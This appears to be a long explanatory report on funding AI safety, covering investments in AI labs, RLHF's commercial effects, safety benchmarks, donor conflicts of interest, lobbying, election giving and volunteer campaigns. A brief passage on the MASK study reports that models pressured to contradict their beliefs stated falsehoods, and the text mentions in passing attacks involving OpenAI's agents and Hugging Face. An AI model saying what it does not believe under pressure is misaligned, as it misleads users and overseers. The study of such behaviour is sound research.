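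Critics reply that an investment signals approval and makes it awkward to speak out against the company later. Some wish that people worried about AI had agreed not to help start another company of this kind. Tallinn accepts that the signal was a real drawback, and discussed it with MIRI's leaders at the time. He concedes that having investors who cared about safety may have helped Anthropic recruit, but doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he hadn't invested.

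His policy depends on the difference between a gift and an investment. Open Philanthropy's gift to OpenAI bought no shares, so it produced no money for later safety work. An investor gets shares and, if the company succeeds, can use the profit to fund grants. Suppose someone invests $10 million, and there is a 90% chance that another investor would otherwise have bought the same shares. On average, the company has only $1 million more than it would have had. If the shares rise fiftyfold and the investor gives all the proceeds to safety work, that work receives $500 million. The investment then does more harm than good only if a dollar of early capital does more than 500 times as much harm as a later dollar spent on safety does good.

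This calculation favors the investor. The other buyer might also have given away some of the profit. The $500 million arrives years after the company began to affect the race, when safety work has far more money and an extra dollar probably does less good. An early dollar could also do unusual harm if it helped found a company that made its rivals hurry. Even so, a profitable investment that somebody else would have made is easier to defend than a gift to the same company, provided the profit goes to safety.

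### How a safety method made chatbots useful

Donors can also speed up AI without backing an AI company, because research that makes a system safer often makes it more useful. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paul Christiano, an OpenAI researcher who also advised Open Philanthropy, published an influential version in 2017 with colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. OpenAI was still a charity, so donations paid for its share of the work.

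The researchers were trying to solve a safety problem. It is hard to write down exactly what an AI system should do, and a system that follows a badly written goal can do damage. RLHF lets people judge the system's behaviour instead:

1. The system produces two answers, and a person picks the better one.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give each answer a score.
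3. The system practises producing answers that get high scores.

The reward model learns scores that fit people's choices. If answers A and B have scores *r*A and *r*B, it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(*r*B − *r*A))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring one a 73% chance. In the 2017 experiments, a person taught a simulated robot to do a backflip without anyone defining a backflip in code, using about 900 comparisons that took less than an hour to make.

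Language models needed RLHF for a different reason. A model trained only to continue text may answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of an ordinary model more than 100 times its size. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which came out that November. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January, and other companies rushed to release competitors.

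Critics conclude that RLHF, a safety method, made chatbots marketable and so brought billions of dollars into capabilities work. Christiano replied in a January 2023 essay that RLHF had so far added little to the commercial value of AI, because companies could get nearly the same result by training a model to imitate good answers that people had written. He argued that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable, and that holding it back might have hidden what language models could do, making progress more sudden once companies found out. He also thought that researchers have to get simple methods working before they can study harder problems, but he warned against treating every advance in RLHF as an advance in safety.

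OpenAI's 2022 experiment partly supports Christiano. Imitation alone made the model's answers much better, and RLHF improved them further. Several companies had the skill and motive to develop the method, so a long delay seems unlikely. But Christiano was defending his own work, and even a few months could have mattered if ChatGPT's success set off the race.

His reply also has a price. If others would soon have developed RLHF, they would also have supplied most of its safety benefits. Suppose the method does an amount *S* of good for safety and an amount *H* of harm by speeding AI up, and let *q* again be the probability that somebody else would have paid for the work. If their version would have been equally good and equally early, the donors' effect is

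(1 − *q*) × (*S* − *H*)

A high *q* makes the effect small, but it can't turn a harmful gift into a good one. The gift was good only if *S* is greater than *H*, and people who work on AI safety still disagree about whether it is.

### When safety tests measure capability

In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues published *Safetywashing*, a study of whether common safety tests measure anything other than how capable a model is. They collected dozens of models' results on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then used principal component analysis, which summarises many measurements in a few numbers, to give each model a single capability score. This score captured about three-quarters of the variation between models. Finally, they calculated the correlation between each safety test and the capability score. A correlation of 1 means that more capable models always rank as safer, and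 −1 that they always rank as less safe.

| What the test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Judging right and wrong in written examples (ETHICS) | about 0.8 |
| Avoiding common false beliefs (TruthfulQA) | about 0.8 |
| Behaving ethically in text-based games (MACHIAVELLI) | about −0.5 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for making weapons (WMDP) | about −0.9 |

Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting general progress as progress on safety. A company could make its next model larger, get a higher TruthfulQA score and announce that the model was safer. A donor who paid for a higher score on that test would probably be paying for something companies were about to produce anyway. But the correlations between safety and capability scores don't show that safety research improves capabilities, because both scores may rise simply because a model is larger.

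The models in the study are now several generations old. In 2025 Ren and another group published MASK, a test that measures a model's honesty separately from its accuracy. They first established what a model believed, then pressured it to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Greater capability improves scores on some safety tests, but it doesn't produce good behaviour on its own, as the attack on Hugging Face also showed.

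### Did these gifts matter at all?

Someone who thinks giving is pointless can't use the same gift to argue both that donors change nothing and that they helped start the AI race. If Open Philanthropy's grant or Tallinn's investment changed the course of AI, then individual donors matter, and the strong form of the inevitability claim is false. The worry is then whether their effect is good or bad. If neither changed anything, the inevitability claim gains some support, at least for well-known laboratories that many investors want to back.

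That support doesn't extend easily to safety work. The defenders of both decisions say that other people would have paid for the capabilities work, which is plausible because it promised a profit. They needn't believe the same about the safety work, and then the two parts of a gift have different values of *q*:

(1 − *q*S) × *S* − (1 − *q*H) × *H*

Suppose a gift funds safety work that does 10 units of good and capabilities work that does 20 units of harm. If there is a 50% chance that others would have funded each part anyway, the gift's expected effect is 5 − 10 = −5. But if the chance is 30% for the safety work and 90% for the capabilities work, it is 7 − 2 = +5. A donor who thinks capabilities are close to inevitable may therefore worry less about speeding them up. This argument is convenient for anyone who wants to invest in an AI company, so they should have evidence for the 90% before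 relying on it.

A gift that might do harm can still be worth making, but its expected benefit is smaller. If a grant has a 60% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected effect is 60 − 40 = 20 units of good. Without the risk of harm, it would be 60. Donors can avoid much of this loss by choosing work that doesn't also make AI more capable or easier to sell, such as outside testing or campaigns for safety laws.

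Funders argue about whether their grants help or harm. Tallinn says this keeps coming up in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's discussions. Manifund says the organisation that runs the fund's grant rounds set up a panel of nine outside groups in 2026 to advise on grants whose balance of good and harm is in dispute, and consulted them on 30 to 35 proposals. The panel can't veto anything, but a second opinion can catch one funder's mistake, and under the unilateralist's curse one such mistake is enough for a harmful grant to go ahead.

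### Funders with a stake in AI companies

Personal and financial ties make it harder to judge a grant fairly. Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017 that Dario Amodei and Christiano, both then at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Readers could then take this into account, but the people advising on the grant still had close ties to those receiving it. Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei later married, and he joined Anthropic in 2025.

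Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, tells its staff to politely refuse gifts from grantees when they can, disclose any worth more than $50, and get approval before accepting outside payment. These rules cover small benefits to staff, but funders can own shares worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Forbes India put Moskovitz and Tuna's stake in Anthropic at about $500 million in November 2025. They had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle earlier that year so that any large profit would go to philanthropy and to avoid any suspicion of a conflict of interest. They can no longer get richer from the stake, but they will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

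Coefficient Giving went further on 22 October 2026, when it said it expects to invest in several for-profit companies working on AI safety or biosecurity, because some of the most important work happens there. By default it will give the shares it receives to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides mosquito nets, so that neither Coefficient Giving nor Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation keeps a financial interest in companies that Coefficient Giving's policy work could affect. The Against Malaria Foundation warns in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) that the shares won't produce cash for some time and that their value is uncertain. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving expects to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in this way before the end of 2027.

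The policy removes the most direct conflict, but Coefficient Giving could still gain indirectly from the companies' success. It has supported the malaria charity for 15 years, and if the shares became very valuable, it might give the charity less of its own money and spend the savings elsewhere. A promise not to reduce its other grants to the charity would prevent this.

Even after Coefficient Giving gives away its own shares, its donors may still hold theirs. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls the organisation a favourite of Anthropic's executives and quotes its head, Alexander Berger, on AI companies: "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves." But much of the money for monitoring those companies may soon come from people who got rich working for them. TNW points out that founders' shares, employees' shares and company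 budgets all depend on the same few businesses.

Even if no one gives improper orders, Anthropic's employees might sincerely prefer research that fits their employer's approach and give little to groups that want the company to stop. Those groups would grow more slowly, and others would learn which conclusions attract money. Drug companies that pay for research on their own medicines create a similar problem, even when the researchers are honest. But thousands of employees won't all agree, and some may fund their employer's critics. Governments also pay for some safety research.

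So far this is mostly a worry about incentives, with little evidence that AI money has changed anyone's findings. Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds, helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents, though an equally critical report on Anthropic would be a harder test of its independence. Researchers could also check over the next few years whether groups that call for binding limits on AI companies receive less new money than similar groups that don't.

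Some funders avoid the problem by refusing AI companies' money. The Astralis Foundation, for example, takes nothing from major AI companies or their employees. It pools gifts from well over a dozen donors, none of whom dominates. It had raised more than $60 million in 2026 by August, so a funder can grow quickly without AI companies' money.

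## What can a small donor do that a large funder cannot?

The Astralis Foundation raised more than $60 million from well over a dozen donors, so most of them probably gave far more than an ordinary person could. People who encourage small gifts say that an individual can act faster than a foundation, help people whom no foundation knows, make organisations less dependent on one funder, and pay for work that foundations avoid. The last argument is the strongest, mostly because American tax and election law treats individuals and foundations differently.

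### Speed

A small donor who knows the organisers of a project can send them money the same day they ask. Coefficient Giving aims to decide within three months on applications to its open programmes for training and events. A project may not be able to wait that long if it has to book a venue or hire somebody who has another offer.

Other funders have become much faster, though. Manifund lists these times, which are mostly the funders' own averages or targets:

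| Funder | Size of grant | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, Rapid Grants | up to $20,000 | 5 days on average |
| Falcon Fund | mostly $25,000–$150,000 | about a week |
| BlueDot Impact, Career Transition Grants | up to $200,000 | 12 days on average |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not published | first response within 21 days |
| Transformative AI Fund | usually under $150,000 | 6–8 weeks, currently longer |

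A small donor can still give money in less than five days, but few projects need a few hundred dollars that quickly. Speed matters more when a project falls outside what the fast funders support, because it has no other source of quick grants.

### Knowing someone a foundation doesn't

EA Funds, which pools donors' money and employs people to choose grants, argues that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project happens, and that many institutions don't make grants that small. A donor may also know things about a person that wouldn't appear on an application form, such as how they behave when a project goes wrong. This kind of knowledge could be valuable, because MATS could predict little about its participants' performance from their applications.

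However, most donors know only a few people in the field. EA Funds argues that individuals mainly hear about organisations with communications staff and wide networks, and that these organisations are the least likely to need another dollar. EA Funds has an interest in this conclusion because it wants donors to give through its own fund, but it concedes that some well-connected donors may choose better than a fund would. People also tend to overrate their friends. Even a donor who judges a friend accurately can't tell from that whether a stranger would do more with the same money.

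A donor can often pass on what they know about a friend without giving money. They can recommend the friend to BlueDot, whose grants start at $100, or suggest that the friend post a proposal on Manifund. The donor's own money helps when funders don't have time to check the recommendation, or when the friend needs a few hundred dollars to produce a first result that funders could judge.

### Depending on one funder

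An organisation that gets nearly all its money from one funder can't easily disagree with it, and may have to close if the funder changes its mind. When Holden Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy, he said he was nervous about providing more than half of a group's budget, although it sometimes provided 95%. He thought each dollar from other donors led to some extra funding, but less than another dollar.

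An organisation needs many small gifts to become independent of a large funder. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (2025), 2,171 donors gave $1.5 million that year through its public Emerging Challenges Fund, or about $690 each. Replacing a funder that supplies $8 million of an organisation's budget would take more than 11,000 such donors. But about 180 of these donors could keep a group that costs $500,000 a year open for three months while it looked for another funder.

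The donors also have to decide for themselves whom to fund. If they copy Coefficient Giving's published grants, they will probably stop giving when it does.

US law gives small gifts some extra weight. A charity usually needs to get at least a third of its support from the public over five years, or the tax authorities may treat it as a private foundation, which faces stricter rules. Money from any one person, company or private foundation counts as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total. Suppose a charity receives $2 million from one foundation and $1 million in small gifts. Only $60,000 of the foundation's money counts, so public support is $1.06 million out of $3 million, or 35%. With $100,000 less in small gifts, it would be 33.0%, just below the one-third threshold. This only affects some charities, because those that narrowly miss can use a more lenient test, and grants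 from other public charities usually count in full.

### Research charities and lobbying groups

Most AI safety research groups in the United States are 501(c)(3) charities. Donors can deduct their gifts, but the charities can do only limited lobbying and may not support or oppose candidates. Gifts to a 501(c)(4) group aren't deductible, but the group can lobby without limit for its social purpose and do some election work, as long as election work isn't its main activity.

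Private foundations, most donor-advised funds and most employers' matching schemes can give little or nothing to 501(c)(4) groups. Other funders are allowed to but worry about their reputations. Coefficient Giving gave $3 million in 2024 to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a 501(c)(4), but such grants seem to have been rare. Individuals face neither obstacle, including billionaires who give personally, so small donors have this advantage over institutions but not over rich individuals.

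In 2026 some people used these facts to argue that donors should move their gifts from research to lobbying, even if they lose the tax deduction. They compared gifts that cost the donor the same amount after tax. Suppose someone with an income of $5 million gives $1 million to a 501(c)(3). Under rules that began in 2026, the first 0.5% of income given, here $25,000, isn't deductible. The other $975,000 saves federal tax at 35%, or $341,250, so the gift costs the donor $658,750 after tax. For the same cost, the donor could give $658,750 to a 501(c)(4).

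If *s* is the tax saved per dollar given to research, then a dollar for lobbying has to do this many times as much good to be the better choice:

1 / (1 − *s*)

For the rich donor, *s* is about 0.34, so the answer is 1.5. State taxes can raise it further. The answer is close to 1 for Americans who take the standard deduction, because they save little or no tax by giving to charity. Ordinary donors therefore give up less than rich ones when they choose a lobbying group.

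### Checking the figures on lobbying

The case for moving the money also depends on how neglected lobbying is. Supporters of the move say the AI industry spent over $100 million lobbying the US government in 2025, more than 300 times the $310,000 spent by the biggest AI safety 501(c)(4).

The $100 million seems to rest on an estimate that lobbying firms earned almost $92 million from AI-related work in the first three quarters of the year. But American disclosure forms list the subjects a client lobbied on, not how much it spent on each, so the estimate could include the whole bill of a company that lobbied about taxes, trade and AI. Another figure, $36 million for eight large technology companies in half a year, covers everything they lobbied about. Some of this lobbying may also have supported safety rules.

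The $310,000 is only what the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety spent, so the comparison is between one group and an entire industry. It leaves out other safety groups and advocacy that doesn't count as lobbying. Tax status can't fully explain why the sum is so low. A 501(c)(3) can choose a formula that lets it spend on lobbying 20% of the first $500,000 of its budget, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to $1 million a year. Under that formula, a research charity with a budget of $3.2 million could legally have spent the same $310,000.

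Supporters also searched for the word "policy" among the 158 grants that Coefficient Giving made for work on advanced AI in 2025, and counted only three policy grants. A reader named several more, each worth over $1 million, and the person who made the count agreed that the search was not a reliable method.

There is probably still a large gap. Even if only a tenth of the $100 million went on opposing rules that safety groups want, that $10 million would be about 32 times what the Center's lobbying arm spent. But this ratio, like the one between safety funding and capital spending, doesn't show what one more dollar from a donor would do. Supporters point to a bill that would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before selling to countries the government considers a threat. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of a larger defence bill, but Congress dropped it after NVIDIA lobbied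 against it. This suggests that a rich company's lobbying can work, but it isn't evidence that a small group could have saved the bill with another $10,000.

Not every advocacy group accepts small gifts. ControlAI, which campaigns to prevent human extinction from AI and has briefed more than 250 lawmakers, was accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more.

### Why candidates need many donors

Under election law, a billionaire and an engineer have the same limit on what they may give a candidate for Congress, which is $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. A candidate who wants to raise $1 million this way needs at least 143 donors, however rich they are. Only US citizens and permanent residents may give.

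Rich donors can get around the limit by giving to a super PAC, a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with the candidate it supports. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* (2026) explains why campaigns prefer direct gifts, known as hard money. The candidate can spend them on whatever the campaign needs most, such as staff or rallies, while a super PAC has to guess what would help, and a wrong guess can hurt the candidate. Transformer's main donor is Coefficient Giving, but the article's figures come from public filings with the Federal Election Commission.

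By the end of March 2026, Anthropic's employees had made 302 gifts to campaigns, worth more than $880,000. The average was over $12,500 per donor, which implies about 70 donors. The median donor gave $6,500 in total. Three people gave about $285,000 combined, almost a third of the money, by supporting many candidates. OpenAI's employees made 162 gifts worth more than $300,000.

The two candidates who received the most money from Anthropic's staff had both written state laws on AI. Alex Bores, the main author of New York's RAISE Act, received $186,000, which would take at least 27 people giving the maximum. Scott Wiener, who led the effort to pass California's 2025 law on AI transparency, received more than $110,000. These sums can matter in a congressional race, but the donors have highly paid jobs at companies that the laws cover, and their typical single gift was the full $3,500. The limit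 on how much each person can give helps someone who gives $50 much less than it helps these donors.

Donors may also find it easier to meet senior officials. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested this in a field experiment published in 2016. A political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, all of whom had given to campaigns. It told a random selection of the offices that the visitors were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when the visitors were described as donors. Because the offices were selected at random, the label very probably caused the difference. The experiment did not measure how anyone voted afterwards.

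### How Alex Bores's race ended

Bores was running for the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. He wanted companies to report on their most advanced models and let independent experts test them. He also wanted the government to have emergency plans, possibly including a way to shut an AI system down. Supporters of such rules think companies racing each other can't be relied on to keep voluntary promises.

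Leading the Future, a super PAC, opposed him. Its funders include the investment firm a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The PAC says it wants a single national framework with strong safeguards that protects children and other users, keeps the United States ahead of China and creates jobs. People on this side often argue that strict or conflicting state laws would slow American companies down without making anyone much safer. Both sides say they want AI to be safe, but they disagree about how strict the rules should be and whether states should write them.

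Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores, while super PACs that favour AI safety spent well over twice as much supporting him. It puts the AI groups' total at over $27 million. Our Town Downtown's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Dem Nomination in Crowded Race* gives $27 million as the total for all super PACs, so the two articles may define the total differently. On either figure, the $186,000 from Anthropic's employees was less than 1% of outside spending.

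Bores lost on 23 June 2026. With most of the votes counted, he had 35% and Micah Lasher had 39%. The retiring congressman and the state's governor supported Lasher, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg backed him with at least $10 million. Lasher didn't present his win as a victory for the AI industry, and in his speech he told the two big AI companies involved, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you".

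The result doesn't show that political gifts are useless. Bores was the underdog from the start, and some observers think the attacks on him made him better known. The attacks also led other rich donors to support him, so the spending on the two sides partly cancelled out. But the race counts against the idea that safety campaigners lose only because the industry outspends them.

A donor can estimate the value of a gift to a close race by guessing how far donations shift a candidate's chance of winning. Suppose an extra $1 million in direct gifts would raise that chance by five percentage points. A $3,500 gift would then have about a one in 5,700 chance of changing who wins. Whether that is a good use of $3,500 depends on how much one of 435 members of the House can do about AI, and on whether the donor is right about which policies would help.

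### Giving before other donors arrive

Small donors may also be able to give at a better time. Jeff Kaufman's *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (December 2025) made this argument when many Anthropic employees looked likely to become rich donors. Kaufman, who usually gives away 50%, was considering using his savings to give more.

His example is a charity that will get $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 could split it evenly between the two years or give it all now. Both plans include $100,000 this year, so the donor is only choosing when to give the other $100,000. That money would raise the charity's funding by 9% this year but only 1% next year.

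Under the logarithmic model of funding, that $100,000 does this much good in each year:

- this year: ln(1.2/1.1) = 0.087
- next year: ln(10.1/10) = 0.010

Giving it now does almost nine times as much good as giving it later. If value grows with the square root of funding instead, giving now does only about three times as much good.

This depends on the new money arriving and going to the same charity or to similar work. Kaufman himself warned that Anthropic could fail, or that its employees might have to wait years to sell their shares or might want to fund other things. Suppose the charity is equally likely to get $10 million next year or only $1 million again. If it gets $1 million, the $100,000 does 0.095 of good next year, slightly more than now. The average for next year is about 0.053, so giving now is only 1.7 times as good as waiting.

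This advantage is small, and the case for waiting outweighs it. A donor who waits can invest the money, see which organisations do well and hear what other funders plan. If this lets them find a charity twice as effective, they should wait. Savings also let donors respond to emergencies. When FTX collapsed in 2022, groups that had relied on its money suddenly needed other donors, and anyone who had given everything away couldn't help.

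Kaufman was right that more money was coming. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, and donations to AI safety roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026. But nearly half of the increase came from Coefficient Giving, not from new donors. Someone deciding now has to guess whether funding will grow as fast again.

Large funders can make the same calculation. Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 funding for the global health charities that GiveWell recommends from $175 million to $1 billion, partly because it expected more donors in later years. EA Funds, which reports this, wants a similar surge for AI. If large funders bring enough of their spending forward, money will be less scarce now relative to later, and small donors will gain less by giving early.

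### Letting someone else choose

All these advantages depend on the donor choosing well, which takes time that most people don't have. Suppose 40 hours of research would make a gift 20% more effective. For a gift of $1,000, the improvement is worth $200, or $5 an hour. For $100,000, it is worth $500 an hour.

A donor lottery solves this problem. A hundred people each put in $1,000, and one of them, chosen at random, decides where the whole $100,000 goes. Each has a 1% chance of directing $100,000, so on average they still direct $1,000. Only the winner has to do the research, and the larger sum gives them a good reason to do it properly. The winner can also use services closed to small donors. The main drawback is that 99 of the 100 people don't get to choose where the money goes, which many donors would dislike. If a 501(c)(3) charity runs the lottery, the winner also can't give the money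 to a political candidate.

Someone who doesn't want to do research could give to organisations that Coefficient Giving already supports. Even if the gift displaces some of Coefficient Giving's money, it should do about as much good as the funder's last dollar, provided the displaced money goes to something nearly as good. But a donor who does this gives up every advantage of being small.

Longview Philanthropy, a professional adviser, suggests that donors with more than $100,000 support projects that the largest funders are unlikely to pay for in full, that need money from a particular kind of donor, or that would benefit from having more donors. The reasoning also applies to smaller donors, but they have to find the projects themselves or use a fund.

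### Which funds still take small gifts

The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026, was for years the obvious choice. Since 2017 it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, averaging about $42,000, often to people no other funder knew.

*Closing the LTFF* gives several reasons. Other funders had begun making many of the same kinds of grants, and the fund's managers, most of whom had other jobs in the field, thought they could do more good elsewhere. The fund was also part of a larger charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism. Grants to individuals, companies and projects close to politics took disproportionate time and created legal risks for the Centre, although these were often the grants that excited the managers most. So even a fund created for unusual projects faced some of the pressures that make foundations cautious.

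About $2.8 million of its remaining money is going to existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million is going to its successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The successor takes donations of any size, but it had published no grants by 1 November 2026, so donors can't yet judge its choices.

Longview is closing its public fund too. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* (2026) reports that the fund had granted more than $3.5 million since 2022. The company's private Frontier AI Fund raised far more in much less time, $20 million in its first nine months, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*. The remaining options depend heavily on how much someone has to give:

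| Where to give | Size of gift |
|---|---|
| Longview's advice for major donors | at least $1 million a year |
| Coefficient Giving | more than $250,000 a year |
| Longview's private funds | more than $100,000 |
| Lightcone Commons | no strict minimum, but donors should see some chance of giving $50,000 in a round |
| Transformative AI Fund | any size |
| Projects on Manifund | no minimum listed |

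The two closures also affect people who rely on outside evaluators. Giving What We Can, which helps people give more effectively, used to divide its Risks and Resilience Fund between the two funds that are closing. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) reports that the organization approached eight possible replacements, but only one, which works on nuclear weapons, was available and ready for evaluation. Giving What We Can plans to assess more in early 2027, including the Transformative AI Fund. Until then, it will hold at least part of the money it has received since October. Small donors who want to support AI safety sooner can give to the Transformative AI Fund before anyone has evaluated it, or choose a project themselves.

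## What do volunteers add?

People with little money to give may still have time. More than 200,000 volunteers helped with the 1954 polio vaccine trial, which had many simple jobs for them to do. AI safety has few such jobs. Most unpaid work in the field is research and technical help, explaining the risks to the public, or political campaigning.

### Research by volunteers

EleutherAI is probably the best-documented case of volunteer AI research. Three people started it on the chat service Discord in July 2020 to build a public equivalent of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI kept under its own control. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) report in *EleutherAI* that most early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. They nevertheless compiled an 800-gigabyte collection of training text and released several models, including GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest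 publicly available English language model when it came out in 2022. Many other groups now test language models with a program that EleutherAI's members wrote.

The volunteers depended on computing power that companies gave them. Phang and colleagues describe members who lost interest, delivered work late or never delivered it. EleutherAI's *Year Two Preface* reports 28 papers in 18 months, but says that doing cutting-edge research on top of a 40-hour week is unsustainable for most people. In early 2023 the group became a nonprofit institute, and more than 20 regular contributors went full-time. It now has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers.

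EleutherAI also shows how volunteers who care about safety can spread capable AI. Its founders wanted outsiders to be able to study powerful models, and didn't want a few companies to hide the dangers. But anyone could use the models for any purpose, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. By EleutherAI's count, people have downloaded its models over 100 million times. Phang and colleagues admit that a group that holds its discussions in public can't screen everything that might help someone do harm.

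Larger organisations soon released better open models, so EleutherAI may have brought public access forward by only a year or two. If so, that limits both the harm it did and the credit it deserves for the safety research its models made possible. Retraining can remove an open model's safeguards, so EleutherAI is now also trying to develop safeguards that still work afterwards.

A more recent project gives a better idea of what a newcomer can expect. In August 2025, EleutherAI ran a mentored research programme with no budget. More than 500 people applied, EleutherAI accepted 142, and 99 were still active at the end. Their work led to at least four workshop papers, which were the first publication for most of the participants who worked on them. The four papers are about continuing piano music, compressing audio, reducing false statements by language models, and how models that process images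 misjudge space. Only the paper on false statements clearly relates to safety, so a volunteer who wants to reduce catastrophic risk should check what a project studies before joining it.

### Explaining AI risk to the public

AISafety.info answers common questions about the risk of human extinction from AI. The YouTuber Rob Miles started it, and volunteers wrote many of the answers and built the website. In a 2023 post, *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*, the organisers reported that 280 answers were online and asked specialists to look for mistakes. By then, small teams of paid editors had spent two three-month periods improving the text, and the organisers were still looking for a volunteer to lead a redesign of the site.

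The project was getting about 20,000 visitors a month, but nobody has measured what they did afterwards, so its possible effects range widely. If the site reaches 240,000 different people a year and one in 10,000 takes up AI safety work because of it, it adds 24 people a year. If the rate is one in a million, it adds about one person every four years.

A related site, AISafety.com, lists courses, jobs, funders and other resources. Its *About us* page puts its costs at about $100,000 a year, which covers one full-time and one part-time employee and expenses such as web hosting. Everyone else is a volunteer. For both sites, a small paid team seems to make the volunteers' work usable.

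### What campaigners claim and what others confirm

ControlAI has published unusually detailed figures on its campaign in the British Parliament. According to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, 125 lawmakers had signed the campaign's statement by May 2026, after 16 months of work, with 93 of them in Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures. The statement describes superintelligent AI as a threat to national security and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

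Paid staff won most of these signatures. About three full-time employees held more than 160 meetings, and roughly half of the lawmakers who hadn't already supported the campaign signed after a meeting. Members of the public also sent more than 10,000 emails using ControlAI's online tools, but lgonza credits these emails with only 5 to 10 signatures.

We can roughly compare the two methods by the hours they took. Three employees working for 16 months did four years of work, or 7,200 hours at 1,800 hours a year. If they won about 118 signatures, each took about 60 hours. If an email takes ten minutes to write and send, each signature won by email took between 170 and 330 hours of volunteers' time. At two minutes per email, the two methods would be about equal. This comparison leaves out the time of ControlAI's other employees, some of whom built the email tools. The emails may also have made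 some lawmakers more willing to meet the staff.

Members of a group that works with ControlAI wrote the post. They disclose this and acknowledge that signatures aren't the same as changes in policy. Other sources confirm part of their account. TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* reports, citing the Guardian, that more than 100 parliamentarians supported the campaign. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* confirms that ControlAI drafted the bill to ban superintelligence that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026. A small organisation can therefore get a proposal in front of Parliament within two years.

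The government has not adopted the proposal. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support Sobel's bill, but the government said a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills of this kind rarely become law without government support. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government has also rejected an emergency "kill switch" for AI models.

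Mass campaigns have sometimes done better. In 2005 the environmental group Friends of the Earth began asking the British public to demand a climate law. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs signed a motion in support. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. But the campaign also had the backing of a professional organisation with 120 to 150 staff, and most politicians already accepted that climate change was a problem.

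Encode, which co-sponsored California's 2025 AI law, began as a volunteer group of high-school students. In 2020 they opposed a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with computerised risk assessments. About 56% of voters rejected it, but the bail industry had also spent millions of dollars opposing it, so we can't tell from the result how much the students added. By 2025 Encode had paid staff, so volunteers can't take all the credit for its work on the AI law.

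What street protests achieve is the hardest to confirm, and even crowd sizes can be disputed. PauseAI's British branch wants companies to stop developing more advanced AI. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports that more than 300 people marched in London in February 2026, and that hundreds marched again after the attack on Hugging Face that July. Another group, Stop the AI Race, asks the heads of AI companies to promise to pause if all their rivals do. Its organiser, Michaël Trazzi, counted nearly 200 people at a San Francisco march in March 2026, while Republic World's *Stop the AI Race* (2026) reported dozens. For a second march in July, Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) reported about 400 people, while Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* gave a lower figure.

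By the July march, none of the companies had directly responded to the group's demand. The group points out that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" in January when a journalist asked about a collective pause. Both marches came later, so neither can have caused his answer. Trazzi had held a hunger strike outside DeepMind's London office the year before, but there is no evidence that it affected Hassabis's answer.

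### Experiments on lobbying, protest and canvassing

Political scientists have tested similar methods on other subjects. In Daniel Bergan's 2009 study, advocacy groups had supporters ready to email their legislators about a New Hampshire bill to ban smoking in workplaces, and Bergan randomly chose which legislators would receive the emails. The emails made legislators about 20 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. In 2015 Bergan and Richard Cole reported a similar experiment in Michigan, in which phone calls from constituents raised legislators' support for an anti-bullying bill by about 12 points.

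These effects are large for such a cheap method, but they may not carry over to AI. A member of New Hampshire's House represents only about 3,000 people and has hardly any staff, so a few personal emails stand out. A member of Congress represents more than 700,000 people, and aides read most of the mail. The New Hampshire legislators were also about to vote on a specific bill, which gave them an easy way to respond.

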